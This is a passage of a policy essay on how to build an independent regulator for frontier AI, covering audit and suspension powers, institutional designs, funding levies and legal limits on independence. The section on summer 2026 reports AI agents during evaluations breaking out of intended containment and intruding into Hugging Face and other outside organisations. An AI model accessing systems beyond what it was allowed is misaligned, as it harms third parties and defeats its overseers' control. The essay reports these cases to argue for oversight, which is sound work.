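# Designing an independent regulator for frontier AI: powers to audit, obtain information, require fixes and suspend models, and standards kept current by scientific review

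## What a frontier-AI regulator would do, and what exists today

A frontier-AI regulator is a public body with legal authority over the companies that build the most capable AI models. It would set safety requirements, check whether companies meet them, order fixes where they do not, and suspend a dangerous model until it is fixed. The European Union has come closest to creating one. Several American states have enacted parts of the design, and the United Kingdom has a well-regarded testing institute with no legal power over developers.

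### Frontier models and the companies' own rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers usually set a threshold for the computing power used in training, and some add thresholds for the cost of that computing or the company's revenue. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so developers guard them against theft. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called "open-weight", and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

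*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that people who work on AI safety still disagree about which risks are real, how likely they are and what would reduce them. Meanwhile, the leading developers have written rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which set out how each developer will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do about the results. A typical framework names a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and lists the safeguards the company will apply if a model becomes capable of them.

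Lawmakers then adopted the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found four duties in all nine: keep a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's risks, and reduce them. Bills that went much further than industry practice mostly failed.

A reader can learn from a published framework what a company has promised, but very little about whether it kept the promise. Suppose a developer announces that its new model stayed below the company's own danger level for cyberattacks. To check this, an outsider would need to know which tests the company ran, which version of the model it tested, how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, and who made the final decision. All of that is in the company's records. A low score could mean that the model is harmless or that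 the testing was weak, and an outsider can't tell which. Developers also use some models only inside the company, so the public never sees them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, starts from the same imbalance. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the report would let them design safety practices and give government the means to verify the results. Even an outside evaluator's work can reach the public incomplete. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript of a parliamentary hearing, Byrne (2026) told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Such evidence can contain trade secrets or help an attacker, so there may have been good reasons for the redactions, but a reader of the redacted version cannot tell whether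 there were.

### The regulator's cycle

A regulator would replace that trust with checks, in a cycle that starts with a technical standard, which is a requirement plus a way to measure whether a developer meets it. For example, a standard might require that a computer system on which a model practises cyberattacks have no connection to the public internet, and that a named engineer confirm this before each test.

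The regulator then has to find out whether developers comply. It relies partly on information that developers must hand over, such as test results and incident reports, and partly on audits, in which independent people check a developer's systems, records and practices against the standard. Testing the model itself (an evaluation) is one part of an audit. In the example, an auditor would read the confirmation records and then try the connection.

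If the auditor finds a live connection, the regulator orders a corrective action, which is a specific change the developer must make by a set date. Some faults are too dangerous to leave until that date, so the regulator also needs the power to suspend. An emergency order can stop the training, use or release of a model until the developer has fixed the fault. Finally, scientists review the findings from audits and incidents and revise the standard, because containment that worked for last year's models may not work for this year's.

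The regulator's functions depend on one another. Without a standard, an auditor can offer only an opinion, which the developer can dispute. If the regulator suspends a model without specifying a corrective action, the suspension has no clear end because the company doesn't know what it must fix. And if incident reports never reach the people who write the standards, the standards will keep describing the failures of older models.

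### The incidents of summer 2026

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. It suspected an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own and that the intrusion had happened while it was evaluating its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Eight days later Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other* that other services had also been breached. Accounts of the scale range from "several" agents, in a British parliamentary letter, to hundreds acting together, according to a lawyer interviewed in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

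The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for similar cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, the company announced that it had found three cases in which its models had gained access to outside organisations. Anthropic said it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which helped run the tests, had left a connection open, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). One of the three models was an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data, took responsibility, and suspended every cyber test that could reach the public internet. Muncaster's *Anthropic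 Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September.

A regulator cannot count on victims to detect and report intrusions. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but the organisations in the Anthropic cases did not. Xinhua reports that two of the three learned of the access only when Anthropic told them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* adds that one had still not heard from Anthropic when the company published its announcement. The evidence was in Anthropic's own test records, which it searched because a competitor had just had a very public accident.

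No authority responsible for AI safety could then order either company to open those records to inspectors, fix its containment by a set date, or stop testing in the meantime. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement and three days after Anthropic's. The American federal government had only a voluntary scheme. California had enacted a duty to report certain incidents, but its law did not require outside audits or provide for shutdowns. Laws against hacking existed everywhere, but they deal with damage after it happens, and it is unclear how they apply when no human intended the intrusion.

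On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of Britain's Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements covered such an incident and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Another Commons committee answered the first question in November, saying that the UK has no mandatory incident reporting.

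### Who can do what, as of early December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the widest reach. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, wherever the provider is headquartered. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and notes that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request. CSIS judges that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The state laws deal with catastrophic risk, defined by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the European rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

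California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill. The law requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on severity. Developers can choose whether to use an outside auditor but must disclose whether they did. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Its first version required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed that requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois's SB 315, which the state had approved by June 2026, does require third-party evaluation.

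California may go further. In December 2026, legislators introduced AB 1, a bill that would place state-assigned evaluators with large developers and allow emergency orders against a model.

A June 2026 executive order set up a federal framework under which companies can voluntarily let the government examine a model for up to a month before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, has agreements of this kind with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, so it has no legal force. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that has not been introduced as a bill. As written, it would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

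The federal government does have some power to act, however. On 12 June it used export-control law to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That step was fast and drastic, but it was based on who was using the models, and export controls offer no obvious way to make a developer fix a fault.

### Ten gaps in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release and depends on the developers' consent to do so. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on what the country lacks. Voluntary cooperation, the committee argues, does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents, and it provides no way forward when the public assessment of a model differs from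 the company's. The committee lists ten gaps:

1. The UK has no definition of acceptable harms and no thresholds for risk.
2. No statute gives the authorities access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on what happens before release (internal use, training and containment) are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
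6. Developers do not have to report incidents.
7. The authorities have no power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Arrangements for liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Most of these correspond to a stage of the regulator's cycle, but the list has no separate item for ordering a repair, the stage between finding out about a problem and halting deployment. That seems a real omission, because an authority whose only remedy is to take a model off the market will probably hesitate to use it over a moderate fault.

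The eighth gap matters more in Britain than the country's small number of frontier developers would suggest. The committee notes that Chinese companies are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap to adopt and hard to control afterwards. It doubts that any single measure would be enough, so it proposes combining targeted regulation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

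The government has not settled on a reply. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that ministers were still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles, including independent verification by experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", and rapid reporting of incidents. He also quoted a letter in which AISI warned, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law making independent testing compulsory (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the verification is voluntary or rests on an international agreement, but neither arrangement would close the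 committee's second gap.

### The case against a new regulator

Many people think existing law and voluntary testing are enough, and they have good arguments. Harm from AI usually occurs when somebody uses a model for something, and regulators who understand hospitals and banks already exist. Baroness Lloyd of Effra describes the British government's approach as having AI systems "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, quotes her and argues that this is not enough by itself. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also prefers sector law, and questions proposals to pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lorica asks whether that includes an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, and doubts that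 anyone could enforce a ban without a clear answer.

Because AI changes quickly, a legislature that writes rules too early can lock in a method that does not work. A British minister made this case in evidence published by the UK Parliament, arguing that the state should first build its own expertise through AISI and that static forms of regulation may suit the technology badly.

Voluntary testing has also produced results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Anthropic reread 141,000 test records and published what it found without being compelled to, and a company that expected a fine might have looked less hard. Reynolds's own argument is that frontier development is concentrated in the United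 States and China, so Britain could lose access to the models if it passed a law that no other country shared.

The argument from sector law is weakest for the summer's incidents, which happened while the models were being tested inside the companies. No customer or sector was involved, so no sector regulator had any reason to be watching. Even for models in ordinary use, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee added that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their models, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. Lorica, despite his caution, would support security requirements for training, mandatory reports of serious incidents with internal models, and real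 access for independent evaluators.

The record on voluntary disclosure includes only cases that became public. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility for it, and Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic behaved well once they knew, but this is weak evidence of what a developer would do with a damaging discovery that no one else could make. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire AISI's work, also report that its access to unreleased models has come under threat.

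Reynolds's point is harder to dismiss in Britain's case, but it has much less force in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, or in the EU, whose market is harder to abandon. It is an argument about which governments can regulate alone. The American order of 12 June also shows that foreigners can lose access to a model even when no regulation in their own country prompted it.

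A new regulator would still face the concerns about definitions and expertise. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. AISI's experience is mildly encouraging, since it has recruited strong technical staff on salaries below private-sector levels. But AISI offers them research and early access to new models, while a regulator would need equally strong people willing to inspect records and defend their findings against a company's lawyers.

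## Choosing the institution, its funding and its staff

The people who inspect a frontier developer work for an employer that can usually overrule them. The regulator's independence therefore depends heavily on who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them, who funds it, and who can block the release of a model.

A regulator can be independent of industry without being independent of politicians, and vice versa. It is independent of industry if a developer cannot change a finding by offering money or jobs, or by threatening to withdraw access to its models. It is independent of politicians if a president or minister can set general policy but cannot dictate the result in a particular company's case. A tax-funded office does not rely on developers for money, but its minister can try to influence its decisions at any time. An industry-funded body has roughly the opposite problem.

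### Offices inside a government department

The FRONTIER Act would put the regulator in the US Department of Commerce. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, receive incident reports, and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary, not the Under Secretary, could suspend a model, and only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

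There is a decent case for this arrangement. A department already has lawyers, secure buildings and a route to the president, so a new office can start work sooner than a new agency. Stopping a product that millions of people use is also partly a political decision, and voters can hold an elected government responsible for it. But the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, including frontier AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

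The bill also provides few resources. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary. The bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers, and allows it to charge very few fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue the main regulations, while also finding staff and premises. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". Congress could still fund the office through its ordinary spending bills. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the bill, had authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

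The manner of appointment is also unusual, because the president nominates every other Under Secretary of Commerce and the Senate confirms them, as the same post notes. The Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes an earlier Senate bill that followed the usual practice, with a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary for AI safety. Confirmation takes time, but it lets senators question a nominee in public about past work for developers and shares in them. The delay seems worth it for an official with this much power over a handful of companies.

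On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would establish an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Schatz argues that AI agents are already causing real harm and that companies should not regulate themselves (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Five days after the bill was introduced, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because a single objection blocks such a request, its failure is little evidence of whether a majority would support the bill.

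A separate bill that Warner published in July would create a similar board. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency (U.S. Senate, 2026). Boards have some advantages over a single official, because members can disagree on the record and a company has to persuade several people instead of one. But a board adds expertise without much independence if one cabinet secretary picks all the members and can remove them.

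Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. This would solve the conflict with business promotion, since the new department would have no industry to promote, but it would not add political independence, because Cabinet secretaries are among the officials closest to the president.

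The EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies that already has binding powers over frontier developers. It is part of the European Commission's civil service, not a separate legal entity, so the EU budget pays its staff and the Commission formally decides whether to fine a company or restrict a model. EU law gives it real protection by forbidding commissioners to take instructions from any national government. But the Commission also runs programmes to promote European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, and it could give up a fine on an American company as a concession in those talks. If that happened, outsiders would see a finished investigation go months without a decision while talks continued, with no technical reason for the delay.

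### A testing institute with legal powers

The campaign group ControlAI favours turning an existing safety institute into the regulator. This is appealing because an institute already employs people who can test frontier models, and such people are hard to find.

The United States came close to this in the June discussion draft, which gave the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) most of the duties that the FRONTIER Act later gave to the new Under Secretary. The news site ArcaMax reported that CAISI would also have received the fees from licensing IVOs, but that its authority would have ended after three years. That is too short for a regulator, because a developer in a dispute during the third year could wait for the authority to end, and few specialists would leave a secure job to join. The July bill does not mention CAISI. The LessWrong post treats this as part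 of a longer decline, and mentions that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had just left. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* adds that CAISI has no funding unless Congress approves it.

Developers may be less candid with an institute that gains legal powers. Their engineers now talk to Britain's AISI as research partners, and might say less to someone who could use the conversation as evidence for a fine. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes and enforces the rules. A frontier-AI regulator could make a similar separation by putting its research and enforcement teams under different managers and setting rules on what information may pass between them.

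The loss of candour would matter less if a statute guaranteed the regulator access to models and records, because the regulator, unlike AISI, would not depend on developers' goodwill.

### A separate commission

A commission has several members of equal rank and is outside the ordinary government departments. The most detailed proposal for an AI commission came from a California ballot initiative, 25-0034A1. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), a fiscal review by the state legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members, an executive director and advisory committees. The initiative reached this review in January 2026, and California still has no such commission.

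Each year the commission would have decided which companies to cover and whether to certify their plans for preventing harm. It could also have delayed some expansions of a system's capabilities, audited companies and issued emergency orders. Its members would have needed demonstrated expertise in fields such as AI technology, AI safety, corporate governance or the economics of technological change.

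That expertise requirement is sensible, but many of the people who meet it will have worked for the companies concerned. The breadth of the list helps, since an economist or a governance specialist is less likely to own shares in a developer. Seven members would also act more slowly than an Under Secretary who can sign a document alone. The delay hardly matters for annual certification but could matter for an emergency order, so a commission needs a rule that lets its chair issue the order first and has the members confirm or cancel it within days.

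Congress can also override a state commission. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

### An industry-funded body under public supervision

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, outlines the proposal. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of release in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

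Both plans take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that oversees American brokerages. Firms that deal with the public must join, and their fees fund most of its work. It writes rules of conduct, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board.

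FINRA shows that industry money can pay for supervision on a large scale. It employs several thousand people and spends more than a billion dollars a year, none of which Congress has to appropriate. Its best-known failure is Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage FINRA and its predecessor examined for years without finding his fraud. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA said lay outside its authority. The SEC, which had authority over that business and took no fees from Madoff's competitors, also missed it, so the evidence doesn't really support blaming industry funding. The more useful lesson for AI is that a regulator's scope matters, because a body that may examine only released models would have had no authority to examine the internal tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026.

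The comparison with FINRA fails because far fewer companies would share the funding. FINRA has around three thousand member firms, so no single brokerage can threaten its budget. If the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the money, and any of them could seriously damage the regulator's budget by refusing to pay. Five established companies might also be tempted to support rules that a new competitor could not afford to follow.

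Nguyen and colleagues consider the FINRA form reasonable, but they worry about industry funding. They compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. They argue that a public majority on the board does not fully remove the danger, because the public members' outside interests can change. They also object that, unlike a financial regulator, a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets. Governments in London, Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo might also hesitate to accept test results from a body that American companies fund.

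They propose splitting the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and industry would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations, and they suggest pairing a defence research organisation such as RAND with a civil-liberties group. This is better protection than board seats alone, because a developer that resents a standard couldn't withhold funding from the people who wrote it. It also requires several organisations and budgets, and nobody has yet run frontier evaluations that way at scale.

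American law also limits what a private regulator can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that kind of power without government control. A Hassabis-style body that refused a release would face the same challenge, so a public agency would have to be ready to adopt or reject its findings quickly.

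| Form | Who chooses the leaders | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary (FRONTIER Act, a bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Congress, with very few fees | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Office (enacted law) | European Commission | EU budget | European Commission | European Commission |
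| UK testing institute turned regulator (proposal) | A government department at present | Taxpayers at present | The department at present | Nobody at present; a new law would have to say |
| California commission (proposed initiative) | State appointments, with required expertise | Fees and a levy on developers | Depends on state law; the president has no say | The commission, by delay or emergency order |
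| Standards body (Hassabis's proposal) | Undecided; FINRA has a public majority | Developers, on the FINRA model | Undecided | The body, once review is a condition of release, with public supervision |

### Evaluating without blocking

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would have a federal body evaluate frontier models but give it no power to block them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that outcome, but there is also a serious argument for it. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models reach the maximum score on the tests, nobody reports how uncertain the results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. A body that vetoes releases on such evidence will sometimes stop a harmless model at great cost. It will also face a lawsuit over every important test, and may start to favour tests that are easy to defend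 in court over ones that find problems.

Warner's July bill would work much like this. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, describes it as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. After testing, the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance with the developer, who would decide how to respond.

Others want government to make the final decisions. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and at least seventeen other organisations asked for mandatory safety standards that government sets and can enforce (ARI, 2026). They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow. Senate negotiators were already working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would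 let Washington block unsafe models*, though the draft would also override state AI laws. The industry is divided, since Hassabis accepts that review should eventually become a condition of release.

The limits of current tests are a good reason to set a high bar for blocking a model, but a much weaker reason to give evaluators no power at all, because some dangers can be identified without subtle measurement. An evaluator who finds a model attacking outside computers through a connection that should be closed does not need better benchmarks to recognise the danger. But without legal power or anyone to call on, the evaluator has to rely on the company to agree.

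The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course. Private specialists do the assessments, while the Commerce Department sets licensing criteria and steps in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, approves of this division. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral. Congress could close that gap with a simple requirement that the Secretary answer each referral in writing by a fixed date, giving reasons that a court or committee could read later.

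### Protection from politicians after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, the United States typically protected regulators from the White House by giving commissioners fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court ended that protection for most agencies on 29 June 2026. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court held 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the protection.

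The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president. Anyone who uses part of that power must therefore answer to the president, who holds them accountable through dismissal. The Court did not fully define executive power, but it said that the power includes issuing regulations that bind private parties, deciding cases in-house, and suing on behalf of the United States. A frontier-AI regulator would do at least the first, and probably all three. A federal AI commission whose members could be dismissed only for cause would almost certainly lose in court.

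On the same day, however, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The Court also left open whether removal protection is allowed for specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and for "inferior officers", who work under a superior officer such as a department head.

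The last category matters for the FRONTIER Act, whose Under Secretary would be an inferior officer. Older cases allowed Congress to restrict the firing of some officials appointed by department heads. But before *Slaughter*, the Court had described that exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority, and an official who writes the national rules for safety frameworks hardly fits that description. Even if a clause protecting the Under Secretary from dismissal survived, it would not protect the decision to suspend a model, because the bill gives that decision to the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

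The leaders of a body that only evaluates models might have a better claim to protection from removal by the president. If the body tests models that developers volunteer and publishes what it finds, it is not obviously enforcing anything against a private party. That argument weakens once Congress lets it demand access. Congress may therefore have to choose between a protected body with little power and a powerful one whose leaders the president can replace. It could also create both, with a scientific body that publishes findings and an ordinary agency that acts on them. The president could still overrule the scientists, but would have to do so publicly because their findings would be published.

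Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, procedural rules that every agency must follow, quorum requirements and supermajority votes. If a five-member AI board had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to act, those three could not punish an unpopular company, or spare a friendly one, without a vote from the other side. However, two members could also block an order against a dangerous model, and a Senate that refused to confirm anyone could leave the board without the quorum it needs to act. These rules suit slow decisions such as adopting a standard or licensing an auditor, but they are a poor choice for emergencies.

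*Slaughter* interprets the powers of the American president, so it does not bind other legislatures. Britain's Parliament could create a regulator whose head a minister may dismiss only for misconduct or incapacity, and California could do the same within its own constitution. A single fixed term of six or seven years, longer than most governments last, would be a sensible start there. A head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the minister. At the federal level in the United States, a fixed term still sets an end date for the job, but it no longer prevents the president from dismissing the head sooner.

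Some political interference is harder to see than a dismissal. It shows up as different treatment of similar models, or as orders issued and withdrawn with no technical explanation. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Warner, August 2026) describes a letter in which five Democratic senators made a similar complaint, calling the administration's review of frontier models unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk opaque. The senators are political opponents of the administration, so their description is not neutral, but without published criteria nobody outside government can show that it is wrong. Favouritism would be much easier to detect if the regulator published its tests in advance and gave dated reasons for each decision.

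### Protection from industry

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the companies it oversees. This seldom requires bribery. Its staff read the same papers and go to the same conferences as developers, and if they depend on a company for information, they may come to see problems as the company does.

Developers' influence through funding is the easiest kind to prevent. If developers choose whether to contribute, they can stop after a critical report. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest agreements that tie several years of funding to several years of model access, including access to internal-only models, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. A compulsory levy set by statute gives stronger protection, because it is a tax that developers owe whatever the regulator finds.

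Jobs are harder. The regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to. Federal ethics law already forbids officials to handle matters in which they have a financial interest, and it restricts how former officials may lobby their old colleagues. It does not generally stop an inspector from joining a company a month after inspecting it. A frontier-AI statute could add a few rules:

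- New staff sell any shares or options in covered developers before they start, and for two years take no part in decisions about a former employer.
- Staff who inspected a developer wait a year before they work for it, and the regulator pays part of their salary if the ban leaves them without work.
- Anyone who begins job talks with a covered developer reports it the same day and hands over the relevant cases.

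The periods are judgement calls. A five-year ban would in theory protect better, but a 28-year-old researcher would be foolish to accept it, and the regulator would end up with people whom no developer wanted to hire. Recruits may also be unable to sell options in a private company, so some would need a trustee to hold them. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a stable profession, with its own career path and scholarships that students repay through public service. That would take years, but it would address the reason people leave.

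The FRONTIER Act sets detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the private IVOs, including disclosure of their funding sources, and would have Congress's audit office report on their independence every year. Its one line on the Under Secretary's office includes no similar safeguards. The office seems to need them more than the IVOs do, because a lax IVO would affect only its own clients, while a captured Under Secretary could license any number of lax IVOs.

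Signs of capture would include findings that become milder between the draft a developer sees and the final version, and inspectors who keep moving to the companies they passed. The regulator might also run only the tests that developers suggested, or never report a fault that the company had not already announced. The regulator can record all of this itself, but somebody else should read the records. A yearly outside review that compares drafts with final reports and lists where departing staff went would cost very little.

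### What a levy would raise, and what staff cost

The California initiative would have paid for its commission with registration fees, penalties and an annual levy of up to 0.5% of each company's revenue from California or, in some cases, of its research spending in the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The state could have advanced up to $10 million to get it started.

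Suppose Congress charged the same 0.5% on all the revenue of "very large" frontier developers, as the FRONTIER Act defines them. To count as very large, a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue over the past three years, along with at least $10 billion in AI spending. That is about $1.67 billion of revenue a year. If five companies sat exactly at the threshold, the sum would be:

- each company: 0.5% × $1.67 billion = about $8.3 million a year
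- five companies: 5 × $8.3 million = about $42 million a year

This would pay for an agency of the size that the Californian analysts expected, but would cover less than half of the $100 million a year in the June federal draft. To reach $100 million, Congress would have to raise the rate to 1.2%, or the companies would need combined revenue of $20 billion. A real levy would raise more than this minimum, since any company above the threshold pays more.

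The definition of revenue matters more than the levy rate. Google and Microsoft earn most of their money from other businesses, so a levy on total revenue would make them fund almost all of the regulator's budget, while a levy on AI revenue alone would lead to repeated disputes over how much of a search engine counts as AI. A young developer might have little revenue and still train a dangerous model, which is a good reason to base the levy on research spending for some companies, as the initiative did.

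A percentage levy also makes the regulator's income rise and fall with the industry's sales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this because Congress sets its budget first, and the commission then recovers nearly all of that amount from the companies it licenses. If five AI developers funded a $100 million budget this way, each would pay in proportion to its share of the activity. The regulator would gain nothing from a boom, and if one developer closed, the others would make up the difference. Congress would still control the total, which is a risk to political independence, so a multi-year budget would be safer. Fines should go to the general treasury. The Californian plan would have put them into the regulator's own fund, which gives a regulator short of money a reason to look for violations.

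Existing bodies give some idea of the scale. In 2025, before its enforcement powers began, the EU AI Office had a little over 125 staff, who worked on promoting AI as well as on the AI Act. The UK institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and advertised research posts paying up to about £145,000. That is high for the British civil service, but leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much, often in shares.

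Suppose a regulator spends half of a $100 million budget on computing, secure buildings and outside contractors, and that each employee costs $400,000 a year with overheads. It could employ 125 people. If a third of them were lawyers and managers, about 80 would remain to inspect five developers, or 16 for each. The regulator could then keep a permanent team on each developer but could not repeat all of the developer's own tests, so it would have to choose which claims to check and rely on developers' records for the rest.

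## Deciding which developers, models and activities are covered

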